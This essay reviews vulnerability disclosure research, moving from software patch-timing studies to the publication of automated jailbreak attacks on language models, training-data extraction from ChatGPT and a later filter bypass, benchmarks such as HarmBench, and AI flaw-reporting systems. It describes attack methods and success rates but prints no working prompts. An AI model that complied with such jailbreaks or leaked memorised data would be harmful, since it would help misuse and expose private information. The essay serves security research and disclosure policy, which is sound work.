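In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested the main claim for full disclosure. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment if it had not yet done so. Disclosure multiplied that likelihood by nearly two and a half. To illustrate, a vendor with a 2 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day has an even chance of releasing it within about 34 days, while a vendor with a 5 percent chance reaches that point in about 14 days.

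Arora and colleagues also found that vendors reacted faster to severe flaws and that open-source vendors patched faster than others. Project Zero's recent reports fit the second finding, as all ten fixes by the Linux kernel, FreeType and libheif projects took 31 days or less, compared with an overall median of 42 days. But an open-source project can count a flaw as fixed once it has corrected its code, while a phone maker has to ship an update.

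Simpler comparisons can suggest that public disclosure slows patching. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, used data released by Arora's group to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. Publicly disclosed flaws appeared to last longer than those that only the vendor knew about. One plausible reason is that finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors hurried to fix those. Controlling for severity can correct for some of this, but the choice between public and private reporting was not random. A researcher may publish because a vendor has refused to act, which makes disclosure look less effective than it is.

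The evidence therefore suggests that publicity speeds up patches, though mostly for vendors of the early 2000s, many of which had no regular process for releasing them. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that disclosure made vendors respond quickly but also increased the frequency of attacks.

### What attackers do after disclosure

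Bilge and Dumitras measured the increase on a much larger scale. Both worked at Symantec, whose anti-virus products supplied records from 11 million Windows computers. One set listed the program files that consenting customers had downloaded since February 2008, including files not yet known to be malicious. Another contained 225 million detections of known threats.

The researchers took malicious files that Symantec had linked to a known vulnerability and looked up when each file had first appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was publicly disclosed, attackers had been exploiting it as a zero-day. They found 18 zero-days, 11 of which had not previously been recognised as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 were each used on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million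 computers studied.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Of the vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011 that attackers exploited only after disclosure, 42 percent were attacked within 30 days.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The researchers counted downloads before disclosure and anti-virus detections afterwards, which are different measures. A detection often means that the software stopped the attack, so some of the later attacks did no damage. Somebody also already had a working exploit for each of the 18 flaws, and the jump might be smaller for a flaw known only to an honest researcher. Vendors often release a patch on the day of disclosure, and attackers can compare it with the old code to locate the flaw. Some of the increase may therefore come from the patch and would have happened even without a published description.

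Attackers also respond to disclosures they expect. In 2011 someone sent the exploit used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as possible. Bilge and Dumitras add that some buyers pay for exploits in instalments, which stop once a patch appears. A credible deadline therefore makes hoarded exploits less valuable, though it may encourage their owners to use them sooner.

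### Whether finding flaws pays

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that if a program contains a huge number of vulnerabilities, removing one barely changes an attacker's chance of finding another. Finding and publishing a flaw protects users only if attackers would otherwise have found it, but certainly exposes everyone who is slow to patch. Rescorla examined discovery rates in several operating systems and found no clear evidence that the supply of flaws was running down.

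Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62 percent were already in the code before the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent, so the supply did seem to be shrinking, though slowly, as half of them lasted at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers are unusually committed to security, and finding and fixing flaws in a carelessly written program might make much less difference.

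Later evidence gives Rescorla some support on rediscovery. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes data that RAND researchers obtained on more than 200 zero-days. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of them each year. On those figures, a reported flaw would rarely be one that an attacker was about to find. But the rate counts only discoveries that became public, so it leaves out any by spy agencies or criminal groups that found the same flaws and kept quiet.

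Peter Swire, a law professor, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the position of a hidden guard mostly helps attackers, while publishing the design of an encryption method mostly helps defenders, because experts can find its mistakes before anyone relies on it. When disclosure would help both sides a lot, Swire favours sharing within a trusted group, which is roughly how ISACs work.

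Swire also wrote that secrecy works best when the first attack matters most, attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt and do not share what they learn, and defenders can change their defences between attacks. Widely sold software meets almost none of these conditions, because an attacker can buy a copy and test it thousands of times in private.

### Exploits that arrive before the patch

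These arguments date from a time when defenders could usually expect some delay between a patch and the first attack, but on average that delay has since disappeared. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers put exploitation at an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. For 2025, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates an average of seven days before the patch.

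The average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers used, and a few zero-days with long histories can pull it below zero. Most of the fall also happened before AI models were good at writing exploits. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier. Better detection could explain part of that rise.

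More direct evidence on AI appeared in 2026, when The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described this speed as undermining the 90-day window. If a model can work out the flaw from the patch within an hour, withholding the written details for another 30 days protects users much less than it used to.

The private stage before the patch may be getting shorter too. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributions, the projects that package Linux for users, for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, others who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. This is a single case, but the RAND figures suggest that such rediscovery is rare.

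Parts of the open-source world already allow much less than 90 days. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) points out that the Openwall mailing lists, which give distributions early warning of flaws, accept an embargo of at most 14 days. A shorter embargo helps only if people can write, test and install patches in that time. An article featured in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore calls for coordinated national and international patching and investment in automated repair. Clearing houses such as Gold Eagle are one attempt to coordinate this work.

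### A simple test

A rough calculation brings these findings together:

expected attacks = attacks per month × months of exposure

Publishing a flaw usually increases the number of attacks per month and shortens the time the flaw can be exploited. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw attracts 2 attacks a month while it is secret and 20 a month once it is public, and that the software goes out of use after a year.

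| Choice | While secret | While public | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret for 12 months | 2 × 12 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Publish at once, fix in 1 month | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 |
| Publish at once, no fix for 6 months | 0 | 20 × 6 = 120 | 120 |
| Report privately for 3 months, then publish with a patch that users install in about a week | 2 × 3 = 6 | 20 × ¼ = 5 | 11 |

Immediate publication is better than secrecy only if it shortens exposure by a larger factor than it multiplies attacks. Here attacks rise tenfold, so the fix has to arrive within 1.2 months. The measured effects make this condition hard to meet when the vendor would have patched anyway. Arora and colleagues' estimate implies that publicity makes patches arrive about two and a half times sooner, while Bilge and Dumitras found increases in attacks ranging from twofold to far higher. The case for immediate publication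 is much stronger when the vendor would otherwise never act.

Private reporting does best in the example because most of the waiting happens while attacks are rare. Its advantage depends on users as well as vendors. If users took three weeks to install the patch instead of one, the total would be about 21 attacks, slightly more than with immediate publication and a fix in a month. If the vendor ignored the private report and no deadline forced it to act, the total would be 24, the same as under secrecy.

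The seven-day rule for flaws already under attack also makes sense by this test. At 15 attacks a month during the private stage, a three-month wait would allow 45 attacks before anyone outside heard of the flaw. Publishing at once, with a fix in a month, would still lead to only 20.

If AI raised the rate after publication to 80 attacks a month, private reporting with a week to install the patch would lead to 26 attacks, slightly more than secrecy. Installing the patch in two days would cut the total to about 11. But AI would probably also help attackers find secret flaws. If it doubled the secret rate to 4 attacks a month as well, a year of secrecy would lead to 48 attacks, compared with 32 for private reporting with a week to install. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for faster patching more clearly than the case for secrecy.

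The test treats all attacks as equally harmful, although two secret break-ins at a defence ministry could matter more than a hundred attempts that anti-virus software blocks. It also assumes that everyone eventually patches. But when Bilge and Dumitras wrote up their results, 58 percent of the anti-virus signatures linked to the zero-days they studied were still detecting attacks, in some cases more than three years after disclosure.

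The test also leaves out benefits beyond the one flaw. A vendor that expects publication may write more careful code, and its competitors can check their own products for the same mistake. The most important input is how much attackers exploit the flaw while it is secret, but the person deciding whether to publish has to guess this, because defenders are least likely to see attacks on secret flaws. The calculation also needs a date when exposure ends, and an AI flaw without a patch may not have one.

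## Publishing attacks on language models

On 27 July 2023, Zou, Wang and four colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that a program could automatically generate a virtually unlimited number of jailbreaks. Many of these worked on both open-weights models and closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The researchers also released their code, although nobody had a complete fix for the flaw.

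Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, and developers could often block them one at a time. That defense became much less useful once attacks could be generated automatically. Schneier, in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, quotes success rates for these attacks of 87.9 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 53.6 percent on GPT-4, 66 percent on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2.

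### The decision to publish

The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack earlier in the same week, according to Metz (2023) in The New York Times. The companies therefore had a few days' notice, whereas Project Zero gives software vendors 90 days.

Zou and colleagues acknowledged that their work could help people generate harmful content but thought it right to disclose it in full. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover them. They expected the attack to add little harm in the short term because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely. But they expected the danger to grow as companies gave models more freedom to act, and they wanted people to understand it before that happened.

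Metz reports that the researchers withheld some of their jailbreaks to limit misuse, though this probably had little effect, since anyone who could run the code could make new ones.

The short notice is easier to defend if no general fix was available. The companies could block particular examples quickly, but a few more weeks might have let them add broader filters before the code was released. Telling developers first was already common practice. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had also given OpenAI and Anthropic early results from *Jailbroken* (2023), another study of jailbreaks published that month.

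### How developers and critics responded

All three companies said they were working on stronger protections, and OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers for the warning. WIRED reported that each company had blocked the published examples but had not worked out how to block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, then sent the magazine new examples that worked on ChatGPT. The first blocks may not have been immediate, because Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found that a published example still worked on ChatGPT.

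The outside experts Metz quoted criticised the safeguards, not the decision to publish. Somesh Jha, a professor who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. Schneier doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said that getting a chatbot to produce offensive text might not cause especially severe direct harm. He worried more about attackers hijacking autonomous systems. Limited direct harm was a fair reason to publish in 2023, when chatbots mostly produced text, but it would be a much weaker reason to publish a working attack on an agent that can send emails and run commands.

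### What defenders did with the attack

Published attacks gave researchers something to test defences against, but at first each team tested in its own way. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. One setting that nobody had standardised, the length of the model's answer, could change an attack's measured success by up to 30 percent. HarmBench fixed this setting and provided 510 harmful requests for everyone to use. Its main measure is

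attack success rate = attempts that produce the harmful behaviour / all attempts

so an attack that works in 60 of 400 attempts scores 15 percent. When Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, no attack beat every defence and no defence stopped every attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

They also trained a model to refuse harmful requests while under automated attack, and it resisted the 2023 attack better than earlier defences had. This is the most direct example of the attack leading to a new safeguard. It is weaker evidence in favour of publishing the attack, because Andy Zou worked on both papers and could have used the attack for training without releasing it.

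In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published a collection of working jailbreaks after sharing them with leading AI companies. They complained that other teams withheld theirs, which made results impossible to reproduce. They argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that most of the harmful information was available through search engines, and that developers could train models on the collection. Within two months of the first version, other researchers, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, were using parts of the benchmark.

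The search-engine argument does not cover every request. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included requests that depended on a particular document or image, because a search engine can hardly answer those. A model that applies public knowledge to one person's plans may therefore increase the danger even if every fact it uses is online.

JailbreakBench also gives a rough idea of how models changed after publication. In its tests, the 2023 attack succeeded only 4 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 47 percent of the time against GPT-3.5. These figures exaggerate the improvement because JailbreakBench used harder requests and a stricter judge of success than the 2023 paper. When Chao and colleagues compared automated judges with human experts, the 2023 paper's method agreed with the experts only 56 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for the judge they chose. A newer public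 attack succeeded against GPT-4 78 percent of the time, so the model was still not secure even though it resisted the old attack.

A popular hand-written jailbreak failed every time on both GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. Publicity may therefore speed up fixes for AI, as Arora and colleagues found it did for software, but the fixes may cover only the known example.

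Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They blamed weak testing, including the common practice of testing a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Shared benchmarks had made this practice easier, even though Chao and colleagues had warned that reused attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

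Researchers were still using the benchmarks and the old attacks in 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for developing attacks and defences together. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used existing attacks to show that a model's resistance depends on its operating conditions. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still consistently get around developers' safeguards, although companies can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they know about it.

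Some researchers think the field now publishes too many attacks. A post on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog, argues that most new jailbreak papers raise success rates slightly without revealing a new kind of weakness. It points out that researchers still test robustness with the 2023 attack rather than its slightly better successors. Colleagues replied that even small studies train people who may later find something important. The post accepts that deployed systems have become more robust, but credits most of the improvement to closed products with many layers of protection. If that is right, published attacks have contributed less to it than one might expect from the number of papers.

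### The case against publishing

The main argument against publication is older than the 2023 attack. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers objected, often with arguments from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) questioned whether those arguments apply to AI. They considered only whether publication increases or reduces misuse, and left out the wider benefits of open science.

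Publication adds little danger if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. Researchers sometimes also justify publishing by saying that a rival team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every team could use it, and they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

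Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow research, how much more work the attack requires, and whether they can turn knowledge meant for defence into a better attack. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot. Ten could devise an attack on their own, 40 more could build one from a paper, and another 150 could run finished code. Publishing only the paper adds 40 capable attackers, while publishing both the paper and the code adds 190. An easy-to-use website might add most of the other 800.

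Defenders may also have already known about the problem or been about to find it. If the finding is new to them, its value depends on how many people start looking for a solution and whether an effective one exists. There may be none if the weakness is part of the system's basic design, or if the attack is hard to detect or too powerful to stop. Finally, the solution has to spread, which is much easier when one company can change a website than when millions of people must each act.

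Software vendors can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. Owners could not fix it simply and completely without giving up their master-key systems, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to resemble the locks more often than software does, because its misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals have already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detection software might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more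 to help misuse than to prevent it.

### How the 2023 attack fares

Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples concern AI as a tool for attacking people, while the 2023 attack targets the AI system itself. Their questions still apply, because a successful jailbreak can give someone a tool for harming others.

| Question | The 2023 attack | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Skilled ones probably would, since similar techniques were public | Publishing |
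| Were attackers already sharing such knowledge? | Hand-written jailbreaks circulated widely, but an automatic method was more powerful | Publishing, weakly |
| Could attackers use it? | The code helped people who could not have invented the attack, though running it took a lot of computing power | Withholding the code |
| Did defenders need the warning? | Yes, even the researchers were surprised that it worked on closed chatbots | At least telling developers |
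| Did more people look for solutions? | Yes, new benchmarks and training methods followed | Publishing |
| Was there an effective solution? | Only for known examples | Withholding |
| Could a solution spread? | Quickly to closed chatbots, but not to every downloaded copy of an open-weights model | Depends on the model |

The table makes a clearer case for announcing the attack than for releasing the code. Developers and their customers needed to know that blocking individual jailbreaks would not be enough, and they could have learned this from the announcement alone. The code helped other researchers test defences, but it also helped less skilled attackers use the method. If the attack was as simple to implement as the researchers claimed, withholding the code would have stopped fewer attackers and slowed fewer defenders.

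The code for *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* had 3,836 stars and 519 forks by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. These numbers suggest wide interest, but they don't show whether it came from students, company security teams or criminals.

### Replies to the case against publishing

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, gives almost the opposite advice about flaws without a fix. *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) argues that researchers should allow time for repairs when a flaw is easy to patch, and publish sooner when it is hard to patch. If nobody can repair the system, waiting only allows more people to start relying on it. Carlini applied this to Glaze, a tool that alters artists' pictures so that AI developers cannot usefully train on them. Artists cannot recall pictures they have already posted, so delay would have led more of them to post work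 with weak protection.

The disagreement is over who can act on the warning. An artist who learns that Glaze doesn't work can stop relying on it, but someone who receives a phishing email written by a jailbroken chatbot has no similar choice. Carlini has followed this distinction himself. As a student he found a serious flaw in his university's enrolment system and kept it secret for four years, because everyone who had built the system had left and students could not stop using it. In the 2023 case, even if companies could not prevent jailbreaks, they could act on the warning by giving chatbots less control over email and other tools.

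Supporters of publication also argue that secrecy protects weak defences from scrutiny. Carlini writes that people can't fix something if they don't know it is broken. The defences that failed in 2025 are good evidence for this, because their users would have kept trusting them if the failures had stayed secret. But a researcher can announce that a defence fails and let a few other experts check the claim without giving every reader a working attack.

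The other common reply is that attackers share methods anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that this matters, but they warn against judging only by the most capable attackers, such as governments. Even if skilled groups share a method among themselves, a lone fraudster might not have obtained it without publication.

Carlini also gives an example of rediscovery. His team found a way to copy part of a closed language model and waited to publish it until OpenAI had fixed the problem. Another group discovered the same attack independently and published it a week later. Attacks on AI may be rediscovered more often than the software flaws in the RAND study, perhaps because many researchers examine the same few models. But this is only one case, and the second group made its finding public, which a criminal would have had little reason to do.

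### Between secrecy and full publication

Delaying publication is most useful when the developer can change something in the meantime. Carlini and his colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days to stop an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT, because the company controlled the service and could change it. Before publishing a cheap way to poison image collections used for training, they warned the people who maintained the collections, who then added checks. A delay helps less with a whole class of jailbreaks, unless the developer uses the time to add further layers of protection.

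Researchers can also publish only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe write that researchers can separately release basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained models and easy-to-use tools. They also suggest preparing defensive tools and releasing them more freely than the attack. However, withholding details makes results harder to check, as Chao and colleagues complained, and may not work for long. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that holding a model back was futile.

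A third option is to share the sensitive parts only with people the researchers trust. In 2019 the University of Washington team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news for others to study, released the larger versions by email request for several months before making them public. Some developers now restrict access to whole models in a similar way. Sharing attack code this way would let defenders run tests without giving the code to everyone else, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a single leak can undo the restriction.

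Conference rules leave most of these choices to researchers. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, tells authors in its *Research Ethics* guidelines to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and to explain their decisions. It also "strongly" encourages them to propose ways to reduce the risks where feasible. The 2023 paper would probably meet this standard with its code included, because it named the danger and gave reasons for publishing. The approach is not unique to ICML, which adapted the text from the code of NeurIPS, another large conference.

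Some researchers hold themselves to a stricter standard. The ethics statement in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* says that the team introduced no new attacks, did not strengthen old ones, and released nothing that would make misuse easier. That standard suits a study of how to measure robustness, but a team that discovers a new kind of attack still has to decide what to do with it. Developers' procedures offer limited help because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

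### Evidence of harm

Criminals and hostile groups misuse language models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports about the terrorist group Boko Haram, and Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025. But such cases don't by themselves show that published research made the misuse possible. The attackers could have found their own jailbreak, copied one from a forum, or made requests that the model would have answered anyway.

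No one seems to have published a before-and-after comparison for the 2023 attack like the one Bilge and Dumitras made for software. Developers could produce one by searching their logs for the published jailbreaks and close variants, then checking what each user asked for and whether the model complied. They would also need to estimate how many of those users would have succeeded with an older jailbreak anyway. The study would still miss open-weights models running on private machines, because developers have no logs of that use.

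## Reporting flaws in AI models

A researcher who wants to warn a developer before publishing has to find out where to send the report, whether the developer regards the problem as a flaw, and whether the testing broke the developer's rules. With ordinary software, the finder usually sends the report to a security address or a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such channels at 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reports of any kind, not even a contact address.

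### Where the software routine breaks down

Repeating the same steps usually reproduces a software bug, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt makes a model reveal private data in 5 percent of attempts, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing the leak (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It takes 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Five of the companies in the study gave poor reproducibility as a reason to reject AI reports, even though an attacker can repeat a prompt until it works.

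Developers acknowledge in their policies that a flaw may have no patch. OpenAI described problems with its models as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. A developer can slowly retrain the model or quickly add a filter, so it may be unclear which fix the finder should wait for before publishing.

A flaw can affect several developers' models, and many companies build products on a model they rent. A report about such a product may describe a weakness that only the model's developer can address. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports or say whose model they use and where to report problems with it. They also cite an earlier team that reported one weakness to several makers of commercial language software. Few of the makers replied, and most left it unfixed.

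Testing an AI model for flaws may break a company's terms of service. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the programme's rules. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that the lack of such protection, and of proper reporting channels, has held back badly needed testing. A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the test touches.

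### The leak of training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities discovered a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data. For about $200 in queries, they recovered more than ten thousand examples, some containing personal information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports that the researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix. The paper came out on 28 November, when the 90 days ended, according to Language Log's *Extracting training data from LLMs*.

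The team also shared its findings with the makers of the other models it had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. These models could leak training data too, but the attack used on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model the team tested.

Other people had already found parts of the flaw. In early August, several independent researchers found the same trick and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they did not realise the output was training data. Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, had noticed related behaviour in April and published its findings that summer, but its engineers took the strange answers for hallucinations (text the model had made up). A shared channel might have brought these observations together sooner, though someone would still have had to recognise what they meant.

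OpenAI was blocking the prompts used in the attack by about the time the paper appeared. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*, the researchers objected that this stopped the exploit without removing the vulnerability, because the model still contained the memorised text. The team's own post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, makes the same distinction. OpenAI had made no public statement when CPO Magazine covered the leak, so outsiders had to test the fix.

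In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter found no leak through OpenAI's own service but still got random text from the same model on Microsoft's cloud. The reporter could not confirm that this text came from the training data. If it did, the fix had not yet reached every provider of the model.

404 Media reported that ChatGPT also began to flag the request as a violation of its terms of service. The technology site Neowin found no explicit ban on such requests in the terms. A researcher checking whether the fix worked could therefore receive a warning for breaking a rule the terms did not explicitly state.

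In January 2024 two Dropbox engineers found a variation that got past the filter and extracted training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) say in *Bye Bye Bye* that they reported it on 24 January and that OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication. OpenAI soon confirmed the leaks and had widened the filter by 29 January. It let Dropbox publish on 19 March, well before the 90 days were up. Dropbox had also reported that some short requests could keep the servers busy for many minutes. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug but added a time limit.

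The second round went quickly because OpenAI ran the service and only had to change a filter. Ninety days was ample for that, but may have been far too short to train a replacement model that memorised less. Publication helped defenders here, since Dropbox built on the paper to find what the first filter had missed. But Breitenbach and Wood say their attack also works on popular open-source models, and anyone who runs one has to supply their own filter.

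### What developers accept and reward

Piao and colleagues collected policies up to about August 2025. At that point, 40 percent of the 264 companies ran a bug bounty, 16 percent accepted reports under a written policy without paying for them, and 8 percent offered only a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often their policies included or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

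| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer reports of flaws that lead to a familiar kind of security breach. Eight said they excluded flaws for lacking demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is true within the computer system, but the user may intend to use the answer to harm someone else.

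The large developers handled reports of flaws in their models differently. OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour from its bounty and took reports of them through a separate channel that paid nothing. Google ran a separate programme for abuse risks. *FLARE-AI* found that, in January 2026, Google's AI bounty covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Anthropic has a bounty for flaws in model safety, but *FLARE-AI* describes it as open only to invited researchers.

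Where companies accepted reports of AI flaws, money was not the main obstacle to reporting. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most comparable software flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious software vulnerability.

Legal protection was much patchier. Some form of safe harbour appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not. Together, these policies covered roughly 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample. Researchers who test the other companies' products have no written assurance of legal protection, even if the company would probably welcome the report.

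Written policies do not always reflect what companies do. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI flaws, but the company fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. More than 15 companies revised their rules on AI flaws in the first eight months of 2025, so the counts may already be out of date.

The problems companies accept reports about also differ from those that reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents in the study, yet only 5 percent of companies accepted reports about them. Part of the gap exists because the incident data rely on media coverage and probably miss many technical attacks. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems and share data with outside researchers, though they do not ask companies to pay for such reports.

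### A common form and a way to pass reports on

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposed a more complete system. It called for standard flaw reports, which give developers the details they need to reproduce a flaw, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, which makes them more willing to test. It also called for a centre to coordinate reports that concern several developers, so that whoever finds a flaw doesn't have to work out who else is affected.

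Longpre is also a lead author of *FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, which turns the standard report into open-source software and automates some of the coordination. The legal protection still depends on companies and lawmakers.

The project began with a comparison of 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bounty page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine offered a route to public disclosure. Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, but only CERT's form and Google's had a field for it.

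Because of those differences, a researcher who wanted to report a flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT would have to complete four forms with a total of at least 30 required fields. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required.

The reporting form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which fields appear next. Later steps cover the affected system, the likely harm, the evidence and any plans to publish.

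The software then produces a file that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the reporter has named. The reporter can just download the file, or have the software send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The researchers who found the ChatGPT flaw could have used it to notify OpenAI and the makers of the other models in one step, though those companies might not have acted on the report.

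The form is a compromise between researchers, who asked for something short, and developers, who wanted the exact version of the model, how the person reporting the flaw had accessed it and which country they were in. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained about confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team made changes.

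These sessions are the only test of the system so far. *FLARE-AI* gives no data on how long the reports took, how many people finished them or whether recipients could respond any faster, and leaves those measurements to future work. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the system, which is encouraging, but reports that are easy to send could still go unread.

### Weak reports and disputed flaws

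A live trial of flaw reporting in August 2024 is better documented. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, and panel members helped write the paper about the trial, so this was not an independent assessment.

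Most reports went back to their senders at the first stage of review. Typically, someone had found one prompt that produced a bad answer, which showed that a known kind of failure was possible but not that it was systematic. The panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a wider failure. People then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

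One security engineer complained about the original standard and the later change, then learned to collect broader evidence. He eventually earned $2,350, nearly a third of the total paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They therefore recommend small rewards for single examples, with limits, and larger ones for systematic flaws.

The panel coped by making quick checks first and reviewing a report in full only if it passed them. If a full review takes two hours, for example, reviewing all 200 reports in full would take 400 hours. If a ten-minute first check removed 150 of them, the total would fall to about 133 hours.

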